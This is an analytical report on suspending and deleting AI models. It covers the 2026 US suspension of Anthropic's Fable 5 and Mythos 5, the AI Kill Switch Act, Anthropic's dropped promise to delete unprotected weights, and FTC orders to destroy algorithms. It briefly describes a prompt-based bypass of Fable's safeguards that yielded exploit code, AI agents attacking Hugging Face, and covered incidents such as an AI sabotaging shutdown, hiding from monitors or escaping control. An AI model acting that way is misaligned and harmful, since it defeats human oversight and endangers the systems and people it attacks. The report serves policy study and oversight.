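The United States had no comparable statute when it suspended two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department barring any foreign national from using either model. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

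Anthropic disabled both models for everybody, although the letter did not order a general shutdown, because it could not check every user's nationality on the spot. OpenAI had made a similar choice when it blocked Italy because it could not easily stop handling the data of the country's people. How far a suspension spreads depends partly on which users or data the company can technically separate.

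Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Commerce relied on. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence for exports that pose an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence. The law firm calls both uses novel. The regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. The department had also said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and the industry had relied on those opinions ever since. A pending bill would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators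 thought it had none.

One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Others could not easily assess the directive's legality because the government had not published the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted.

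The fault was a way around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over flaws this narrow, new releases would almost stop across the industry. It still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and technically grounded process set out in statute.

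The repair took about two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. Government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, Commerce let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. They had been without it for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

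This is a very clear example of suspension until repair. The weak point was in the safeguards around the model, and Anthropic could replace a classifier without changing the model's weights. Deleting the weights would have destroyed something more expensive than the classifier that needed fixing. Neither of Anthropic's two accounts describes any change to its stored copy of the model.

But it is poor evidence that officials know when to suspend. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users over abilities that were already widely available. It also disrupted security teams that were using Mythos 5 for defence, and had to restore access for some of them before everyone else. The official explanation for lifting the suspension is thin. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Howard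 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on working with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but the quote doesn't specify what standard the model had to meet. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power for joint research. These may be good ideas, but they go well beyond repairing one classifier, and a company can't easily refuse such requests while its main product is switched off.

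### The AI Kill Switch Act

Six weeks later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill meant to let the government, in an emergency, slow or stop AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a system's inference (running the model to produce outputs), cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down, none of which would permanently destroy the model, despite the bill's name.

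The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider requiring a graduated set of responses, from reducing the system's speed or share of computing power, through disabling one capability, to suspension and shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues proposed much the same responses in 2023, and the bill uses their phrase "deployment corrections". The bill also lists moving essential operations to an earlier version of the system, which is possible only if the company has kept one.

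After a serious incident, the department could order a model to be shut down or throttled, in proportion to the incident, once it had consulted the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of how the system has behaved, and would break the law if it erased the model. This requirement is sensible because investigators need the evidence.

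The department would check compliance by audit or inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask it to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. This process is much clearer than the Fable 5 letter.

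It is less clear how a suspension would end, because the bill sets no time limit and no test that a repaired system must pass. It also does not define "shut down". An order to stop all inference would presumably stop the developer's internal use as well, which an ordinary release pause does not. But the developer may need to run the model to find the fault, so the department would have to write exceptions into its orders. The bill contains no express power to stop a training run.

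The larger problem is the bill's narrow coverage. It applies only to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud market prices. The operator must also offer the system to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model still in the laboratory would fail the last two tests. On a strict reading, even Fable 5 would have fallen outside the bill in June, because it had earned nothing in 2025.

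"Covered incidents" include sabotaging a shutdown, hiding from a monitor, escaping human control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They count only if they happen outside structured testing. The sponsors cited OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, but *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The timing explains the mismatch, since the posted draft dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

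Lawyers could argue about the testing exclusion, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and an attack on another company's servers plainly does not. The department could also widen the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule. The bill gives it no similar power to redefine an incident, so Congress would do better to fix that definition itself.

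Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made a broader version of this objection. Asked about the bill in a CBS News interview on 2 August (*Transcript*, 2026), he did not reject it outright, but said the trouble had come from unreleased models, so preventing releases would not have helped. The attacking agents had taken about 17,000 actions in four and a half days. Hugging Face defended itself with an open-weight model on its own machines, because the guardrails on commercial services blocked the security work it needed to do. Delangue therefore wanted more open models. He also wanted compulsory disclosure of attacks by AI agents, including records of what engineers had told the agents to do and what the agents then did. By September, he thought existing computer crime laws were probably enough, according to Bolt (2026), in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face's CEO Says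 We Doesn't Need*.

Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it has an interest in this answer. Still, its point about defenders is serious, and the security teams that lost access to Mythos 5 in June could have made it too. It is a stronger argument against careless suspensions than against the power to suspend, since an order under the bill could target one account or one capability and leave defenders' access alone. The bill's timing is harder to defend, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident and the department could issue an emergency order only after deciding that one had occurred. An attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face could end ten days before the department heard of it.

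Congress has not voted on the bill. It went to the House Homeland Security Committee as H.R. 9917 and was still there in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair that month, wanted to pass it before the current Congress ends. In September, Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a separate kill switch bill, but no vote was expected soon, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Florida, meanwhile, sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models, which the House bill does not cover, until the company had independent safety guardrails.

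## The case for deleting a model that cannot be protected from theft

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 cut off Anthropic's customers but left the weights in place. It would not have hindered a thief who had already copied them, because a developer cannot switch off a stolen copy. The argument for deletion is therefore that a developer that can't keep thieves out should delete the weights, even if the model has never been on sale.

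Anthropic accepted this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and promised to delete weights that it could not protect, but it dropped the promise after about 16 months.

### What a thief would get

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) distinguished deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from "merely possessing" one. Pausing a model's release does not prevent either of the policy's two examples of containment risk, which are a thief using the weights to help produce weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping during internal use.

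A thief who steals a model's weights escapes most of the developer's safeguards, because the classifiers and the systems that detect abusive customers run on the developer's machines. The weights still carry the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but a thief can remove it with a little more training, which Anthropic thought would almost certainly cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. Anthropic therefore rated a model on its underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not the finished product would refuse to use them. It also counted a model as dangerous if it was dangerous at any stage of training, so a checkpoint from before the safety training mattered as much as the final version.

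The risk also grows with time. Suppose that thieves have a constant chance $h$ of stealing the weights in any one year. The chance that they succeed at least once in $T$ years is

$$1-(1-h)^T$$

If $h$ is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance over ten years is about 18%. A developer that stores a model and forgets about it therefore takes a larger risk than the yearly figure.

A constant rate is too simple, since both attackers and security teams improve. The harm a thief could do may also shrink as the world gets better at defending itself. Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company relax its protections if, for example, biological defences advanced or the dangerous information became widely available. But Anthropic refused to count other companies' models as a reason, because a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. By 2026 the company had become much more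 willing to take rivals into account.

### Anthropic's promise, step by step

The promise appears in section 6.2 of version 2.2, which Anthropic put into effect in May 2025. That version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ordinary level, ASL-2, called for security that could probably stop most opportunistic attackers. Certain capabilities triggered the stricter ASL-3 Security Standard. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If the company could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

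ASL-3 security had to protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack broadly without singling out a target. Anthropic expected this to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. The work was to include controls planned in 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page. No employee would have permanent, high-level access to the weights. Anyone who needed temporary access would have to justify it, get a colleague's approval and confirm the request on a hardware device. The company would also plant fake weights to catch intruders.

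If a model needed this standard and Anthropic could not meet it immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that were quicker or simpler but gave the same assurance. The company might block some answers or switch to a weaker model for a dangerous subject if the weakness was in how people used the model. For a security weakness, it might move the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else, which is close to sealed storage.

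If the interim measures were not good enough, the policy required stronger restrictions. Anthropic would replace a model that had inadequate safeguards on its use with one below the threshold, then restore the original to customers once it met the standard. If the model's security was inadequate, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights."

The remedies differ because a developer can cut off its customers' access to a model and restore it later, but a thief could still steal the weights from an idle server. The policy applied the same reasoning to training. Anthropic would not train models as capable as the one that required ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Training could then continue even if the safeguards for customers were unfinished.

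The deletion promise in Section 6.2 applied to models that needed ASL-3, a standard that did not require protection against states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or against about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that further tests should confirm that an ASL-3 model would not add much to what such attackers could already do. For more capable models it expected to require ASL-4 security, which would protect against states, but it had not yet worked out the details. The deletion clause therefore did not cover the most alarming thefts, in which a government steals a model that would change what that government can do.

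The clause also had practical gaps. Anthropic would act "promptly", but the clause set no deadline for giving up on interim measures. It did not mention checkpoints or derived models, though either might be enough for a thief. The chief executive and another Anthropic officer would decide whether the security had failed. They had to share their interim plan with the board and with the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but not with any outside inspector.

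Anthropic expected that such restrictions "should rarely be necessary". An isolated network with few users is much easier to defend than a research cluster that hundreds of people use every day, so a competent developer could nearly always move the model to one before resorting to deletion.

### From an option to a promise to silence

In 2023, Anthropic treated deletion as something its executives would consider in an emergency. The company planned to test each model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more processing power. The tests were supposed to give a warning well before a model became dangerous, with a safety margin of about sixfold. If a warning came before security was ready, the company would pause training. If a model had already passed the danger level, the company would immediately lock down access to the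 weights, and the chief executive, the head of information security and others would decide whether the danger justified deletion. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a long pause.

The promise to delete almost certainly dates from version 2.0, the substantial rewrite of October 2024, because the next two versions mainly changed the thresholds and one footnote. The new wording was firmer, since executives no longer had to ask whether deletion was merited. But it put interim measures first, which made deletion less likely.

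Version 2.0 also widened an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, traces the clause's history. The 2023 policy envisaged loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. Version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments had been conditional in principle. The promise to delete was presumably conditional too, since Anthropic could have argued that erasing its own model would achieve little if a careless rival had a similar one.

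Version 2.2 changed the footnote on insiders, meaning employees who might steal the weights. ASL-3 already did not require protection against the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new footnote also excluded every employee whom a state had compromised and every "sophisticated" insider, a term that covered anyone who had access to the systems that process weights or could request it. Anthropic argued that large numbers of would-be weapon makers were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model past its safeguards than by using stolen weights, and that the few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much. For automated research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the AI itself, which does not require theft.

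These arguments are reasonable, but the change came in the same month that Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. A narrower standard is easier to meet, and the deletion clause never applies to a company that meets it. Readers therefore had to check the definition of "protected" as closely as the promise to delete.

Anthropic appears never to have deleted a model under the policy. Its 2024 review of its own compliance mentions small failures, such as tests that finished three days late. In its explanation of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible at reasonable cost. No model had needed ASL-3 before May 2025, so the promise could have mattered for only about nine months, and Anthropic believed it was meeting the standard during that time. The promise may still have given the security team a strong argument for more staff and money,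 though nobody outside the company can tell how much of the spending it caused.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Version 3.4, in force from July, does not mention deleting weights either.

| Version of Anthropic's policy | Stop release | Stop internal use | Stop training | Secure the weights | Delete the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Yes, until safeguards are ready | Access locked down if a model passes the danger level in training | Yes | Yes | Executives decide in an emergency |
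| 2.2 (May 2025) | Yes, and withdrawal if interim measures fail | Implied, since "deployment" covered staff use | Yes, for models of similar or greater capability | Yes | Yes, if interim measures fail |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Delay in two scenarios | Only if "deployment" still covers staff use | Delay in the same two scenarios | Yes, at about the ASL-3 level | Silent |

### What replaced the promise

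The current policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that theft of the weights will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This would probably require security at about Level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, a research institute, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. For such a model, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of dangerous uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat.

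Under the new policy, Anthropic could keep a model even if it considered the model's security inadequate by the standard it recommends to everyone. The old policy would have required it to repair the security or, at ASL-3, to delete the model. Now it would have to discuss the remaining risk in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months with some redactions. If it justified going ahead largely because other companies' models were already imposing the same risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report.

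Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two scenarios, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, and it would delay until it matched them. Anthropic promises nothing stronger than delay in either scenario, so a finished model would presumably stay in storage, where a thief could still steal it.

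In other circumstances, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing", and an April 2026 update made clear that it remained free to do so. In November, it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its six-week delay of the next training run is much like the halt to training in version 2.2, except that no written rule required the delay.

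### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was the worry that a careful company would fall behind careless ones. It had also found capability thresholds much harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.

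This ambiguity is a particular problem for a deletion clause. Anthropic added safeguards on suspicion alone, but few companies would delete their best model on similar evidence. The clause also gave Anthropic a reason not to investigate too closely whether a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report the company's concern that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had done so, since this could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The prospect of having to delete the model would have discouraged it even more.

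RAND's highest level of protection, Security Level 5, is meant to stop the states most capable of cyberattacks when they make a theft a top priority. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that this level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If Anthropic had extended the deletion clause to models that needed such protection, it would have had to erase the first one it built, however much it had spent on security. A company that accepted the case for deletion at that level would do better not to train the model.

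That is a good reason not to extend the clause to higher levels, but a poor one for removing it at ASL-3. Anthropic had met that standard and continues to promise protections at least as strong. It could have expected to give up almost nothing by keeping its promise to delete any model that fell below them. Anthropic did not mention the deletion clause when it explained the rewrite. Perhaps it dropped the clause only because it was dropping the structure around it. Williams and Freund say more generally that Anthropic could have kept more commitments that did not depend on its rivals.

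Most of the public criticism was about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause. Williams and Freund also reacted rather negatively at first. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, since a Risk Report admitting such risks would cause less alarm than a pause. They also feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Some critics complained that Anthropic had let the commitment seem more binding than it was, and they now trusted its promises less.

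Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the details. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old policy, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed the reports on models in internal use, but noted that Anthropic would largely be evaluating itself.

The preference for honesty is reasonable, and it applies even more strongly to deletion, which is a bigger loss to a company than a pause. But critics are right that the old promise was valuable even if Anthropic might have broken it. The breach would have been public and involved a named model, and somebody would have had to explain the security failure. Under version 3.4, the same failure could receive only a paragraph in a long report.

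### What other developers have promised

Other developers have focused on stopping work and guarding weights. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first version, and Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with such frameworks by early 2026. OpenAI's promise to pause at the "Critical" threshold applies to future work and does not affect finished weights.

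At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they chose. A company that discovered the danger only after training could keep the promise by leaving the model in storage.

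The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, is closer to the argument from theft. A company that signs its safety chapter may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. It also has to keep protecting the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. A company that finds this duty too expensive can therefore end it by deleting the weights, though the code does not impose deletion as a penalty for guarding a model badly.

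### When deletion beats sealed storage

One objection to the deletion clause is that it applies only to companies that are bad at security. If a developer cannot keep weights safe even on an isolated network, there is little reason to trust it to find and erase every copy. There may be forgotten checkpoints on research machines, backups in another building and copies with cloud partners.

The need to find every copy is a weaker objection to deletion than it looks, because sealing a model requires nearly the same search. A developer that locks one copy in a vault but leaves five others on ordinary servers has not sealed the model. It must also erase every copy outside the vault, and deletion only adds the copies inside. The developer would probably overlook the same copies either way.

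A little algebra makes the comparison clearer. Let $v$ be the chance that thieves steal the copy in the vault, and $m$ the chance that they find one the developer missed. If the two are independent, sealing the model leaves a chance of theft of $1-(1-v)(1-m)$, while deleting it leaves $m$. Deletion therefore reduces the chance of theft by

$$v(1-m)$$

Let $L$ be the harm from a theft, and $K$ the value of keeping the sealed copy after paying to guard it. Deletion is better when

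$$v(1-m)L > K$$

A careful developer has a small $v$, so it gains little from deletion. A careless developer has a large $v$, but its $m$ is probably large too, and erasing the vault copy achieves little if thieves will find another one anyway. If carelessness raises both chances equally, deletion reduces the risk most when each is 50%. The clause would therefore have been most useful to a moderately competent developer that can account for its copies but cannot defend even one of them for years against a determined attacker.

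Such developers could well exist, since deleting a model and protecting it require different skills. A company can finish erasing copies, and keeping good records makes this easier. It can also encrypt all stored copies and later destroy the keys, which makes even a forgotten encrypted copy useless. Protecting a stored model, however, never ends, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. The company may stop wanting to pay for security long before the model stops being dangerous. If it goes bankrupt or another firm buys it, the model may pass to people who care less about security.

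The value of keeping the copy, $K$, varies even more than the chance of theft. It is low for an old checkpoint that is still dangerous but that nobody plans to study, or for a model whose successor is better and safer. Developers could delete many such files and lose little. The value is high for a new flagship model, or for one that has just caused an incident investigators want to understand. Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of models it has released, so deleting any of those would break that promise.

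Deletion must also come before the theft. If intruders already have the weights, a developer that erases the model destroys only its own copy, which it would probably need to find out what the stolen model can do and to help others defend themselves. A developer that discovers intruders in its systems should therefore seal the model, even though its security has just failed, unless it has good evidence that they left without the weights.

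Deletion also does not protect the training methods. In 2023, Anthropic planned to restrict access to its training techniques as well as its weights, because a thief with the techniques and enough chips could build a similar model. Building one would cost far more than copying a file, so deletion would still keep the model from a criminal gang. It would do less to stop a wealthy state, which is also the thief that sealed storage is least likely to keep out.

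## The case for destroying models built on unlawful data

Some regulators would destroy a model that sorts holiday photos by face if the company had no right to train on the photos, even though few people would want to steal the model and its theft would do little harm.

Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whom President Trump dismissed in March 2025, gave the best-known argument for destroying these models. In *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, she calls the premise of algorithmic disgorgement simple: a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm it develops with it. Courts have long made wrongdoers hand over, or "disgorge", the money they gained. Slaughter counts the model as part of the gain. For a company that took photographs to build a face recogniser, the model is surely the larger part of the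 gain.

In two FTC cases in 2019, Google paid $170 million over children's data on YouTube and Facebook paid $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order, but both kept the algorithms they had built, as JOLT Digest points out. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, contrasted those cases with the agency's January 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo app. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* quotes his statement that Everalbum would "forfeit the fruits of its deception", which he called an important course correction.

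### Removing the gain and deterring others

Slaughter wanted the remedy to take back what the company had gained and to warn other companies that collecting data illegally to train AI was "not worth it." A remedy can take back one company's gains without deterring others.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to add unlawful data to its training set. Let $G$ be the extra value this data would give the model, $W$ the value the model would have without it, and $q$ the chance that a regulator finds out. If the regulator takes back only $G$, the company still expects to gain $(1-q)G$, because it keeps the extra value whenever nobody catches it. A remedy that only removes the gain therefore cannot deter a company that thinks it might escape. Deleting the whole model costs the company $W$ as well, so using the data pays only if

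$$(1-q)G > qW$$

which is the same as $q < G/(G+W)$. If the unlawful data supplies a tenth of the model's value, the threat of deletion should deter any company that sees more than a 10% chance of getting caught.

Deletion deters mainly because it destroys more than the wrongful gain. The company also loses what it put in lawfully, including other data, computing power and its engineers' time. People who want to deter will see this extra loss as the point of the remedy, but it should trouble those who only want to restore fairness, and many scholars begin their objections there.

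The threat is often weaker than the inequality implies. The company keeps whatever it earned from the model before the order. If it can quickly train a replacement on lawful data, it loses only the cost and delay of retraining, which may be much less than $W$.

Deleting the model does not compensate the people whose data the company took. Some of them may care more about getting their faces out of a commercial product than about a small payment, but those who want money need a different remedy.

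### How the Everalbum order worked

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing and organising photos. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it would apply face recognition to their pictures and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. It also alleged that Everalbum had mixed millions of faces from users' photos with public data sets to develop face recognition software, which it then sold to businesses.

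The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete its face embeddings, except those of users who expressly consented within that time. Face embeddings are lists of numbers that software computes from a picture of a face to recognise the person again. Everalbum also had 90 days to delete all "Affected Work Product", defined as models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from users of the app.

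The phrase "in whole or in part" sets no minimum share, so the order would require destroying a model trained on a million licensed faces and a hundred from Ever. Consent would not exempt a model either. This makes practical sense because a company can keep one person's embedding and delete another's, but a single model's weights mix what it learned from everybody.

The order's definition clearly covers a second model trained on the same photos, but it is less clear whether it covers a model trained only on the first model's outputs. Everalbum's lawyers could have argued that such a model was exempt because it never used the photos directly. The FTC would presumably have replied that the company had still used the biometric information "in part".

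For each deletion, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another agency had requested or that it needed to preserve as evidence in a lawsuit, but it had to describe what it was keeping and why. Once the duty to preserve the material ended, the company had 30 days to delete it and confirm the deletion in another sworn statement.

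A breach could lead to civil penalties, which at the time were a little over $43,000 for each violation. Under the FTC Act, each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation, so a company that kept one forbidden model for a year could owe nearly $16 million. During the order's 20-year term, the FTC can demand reports and records, interview willing employees, and pose as a customer. It did not appoint an outside expert to search the company's servers, so it relied on the sworn statement to confirm the deletion.

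The order became final in May 2021, after a public comment period that drew only three publicly available submissions, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*. A year later the company, now called Paravision, told the FTC that it had filed its deletion statements on time. It had closed the Ever app in September 2020 and was selling face recognition to businesses and governments. It described its software as among the highest ranked in the world and said it had trained its products only on public data sets, pictures of consenting employees, and images from foreign suppliers whose contracts required consent.

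Everalbum lost the models it had built on users' photos and had to compete with data it obtained properly, so a supporter of the remedy can call the case a success. It is poor evidence of deterrence, though, because Everalbum paid no money, kept its staff and expertise, and had nearly seven months between the settlement's announcement and the deadline for deleting the models, which may have been long enough to train replacements. A rival could reasonably have concluded that the worst outcome was an expensive year of retraining.

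### What the FTC has ordered companies to delete

The first order of this kind came in November 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Its partner Aleksandr Kogan had run a personality survey through a Facebook app that promised not to collect names or other identifying details. The app collected users' Facebook IDs anyway, along with data on their friends. Kogan trained an algorithm to predict personality from the pages people had "liked", then used it to score the friends, who had never taken the survey. The project covered at least 30 million identifiable Americans.

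The FTC's *Final Order* gave the company ten days to delete the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that originated even partly from it. This wording covers derived models better than the Everalbum definition does, because a model trained on another model's outputs can be said to originate from the first model's data. The order did not require any payment.

By then the order could take away almost none of the gain from the data. Cambridge Analytica had gone into bankruptcy 18 months earlier, and its political clients had long since used the profiles. Kogan and an affiliated company had told Facebook years before that they had deleted the data. Commissioner Phillips wrote in *Opinion of the Commission* that other people or companies still had the data or models based on it. In separate settlements, the FTC made Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive,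 Alexander Nix, accept similar deletion duties, which was sensible because so many parties had held the data.

Hutson and Winters (2022), in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, trace orders to destroy algorithms from Cambridge Analytica through Everalbum to a March 2022 case about children's health data. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their data without proper parental consent. The companies paid a $1.5 million penalty. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc* that they also had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. JD Supra's *No Time to Weight and Watch* found no indication of which algorithms, if any, the order would affect.

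Edmodo, an online platform for schools, settled in May 2023 over children's data it had collected without valid consent from parents or schools. Under the proposed order in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), the company had 60 days to destroy the data of every account for which it had not obtained that consent, and 90 days to delete the models built with improperly collected data. The order included a $6 million penalty but suspended it based on Edmodo's sworn financial statements, with the full sum due if the company had hidden assets. Edmodo had already closed its American service, so it probably had little use for the models.

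A few days later, the FTC announced settlements with two Amazon businesses. The agency alleged that Ring, which makes home security cameras, had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and had used some of the videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds. The FTC said Ring also had to delete videos and face embeddings obtained before 2018 and any work derived from those videos. Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against Home Security Camera Company Ring* describes the deletion more narrowly, as covering recordings that workers had reviewed and labelled for research and the models developed from that work.

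The other settlement, which commentators often list with the rest, concerned Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon paid a $25 million penalty for keeping children's voice recordings too long and mishandling deletion requests. It had to delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings and location data, and it could no longer train algorithms on that data, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon’s Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023). But it did not have to delete the speech models it had already trained. In a joint statement quoted in SafeWise's *What Amazon’s FTC Settlement Means if You Love Ring and Alexa*, Khan, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya warned that Amazon was not alone in apparently wanting to amass data to refine its models. Their warning would have carried more weight if the settlement had required Amazon to delete a model.

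| Case | What the company had to delete | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook data and any algorithms originating from it | None |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Departed users' photos, face embeddings without consent, models built with users' faces | None |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Improperly collected children's data and models built with it | $1.5 million penalty |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Children's data without valid consent and models built with improperly collected data | $6 million penalty, suspended |
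| Ring, 2023 | Certain older videos, face embeddings and models built with them | $5.8 million for refunds |
| Alexa, 2023 | Inactive child accounts, certain recordings and location data, but no models | $25 million penalty |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Images from its face recognition system and algorithms built with them | None |

How much a company pays depends largely on which law it broke. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can seek penalties under the children's online privacy law. Deletion is therefore most useful to the FTC in cases like Everalbum's, where the agency has no other way to make the company lose something.

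The FTC has rarely ordered a company to delete anything of great value to it. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt, Edmodo had left the market, Kurbo may have had no algorithms to delete, and Ring's videos were more than five years old. In 2024 the agency made Avast, a security software company, pay $16.5 million and delete the products and algorithms that a subsidiary had derived from customers' browsing histories, but Avast had shut that subsidiary four years earlier. None of these cases involved a large language model. For a developer like OpenAI or Anthropic, $W$ could be many billions of dollars, so the threat of deletion would be a strong deterrent if the company believed it. But a loss that large makes it hard to believe that a regulator would give the order over a small amount of unlawful data.

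### Rite Aid and harmful use

In December 2023 the FTC used deletion against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose main offence was how it used its face recognition system. The chain had run the system in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of theft. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of others. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group.

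Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected for the system and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies that had received the images to do the same. It paid no penalty and was in bankruptcy at the time.

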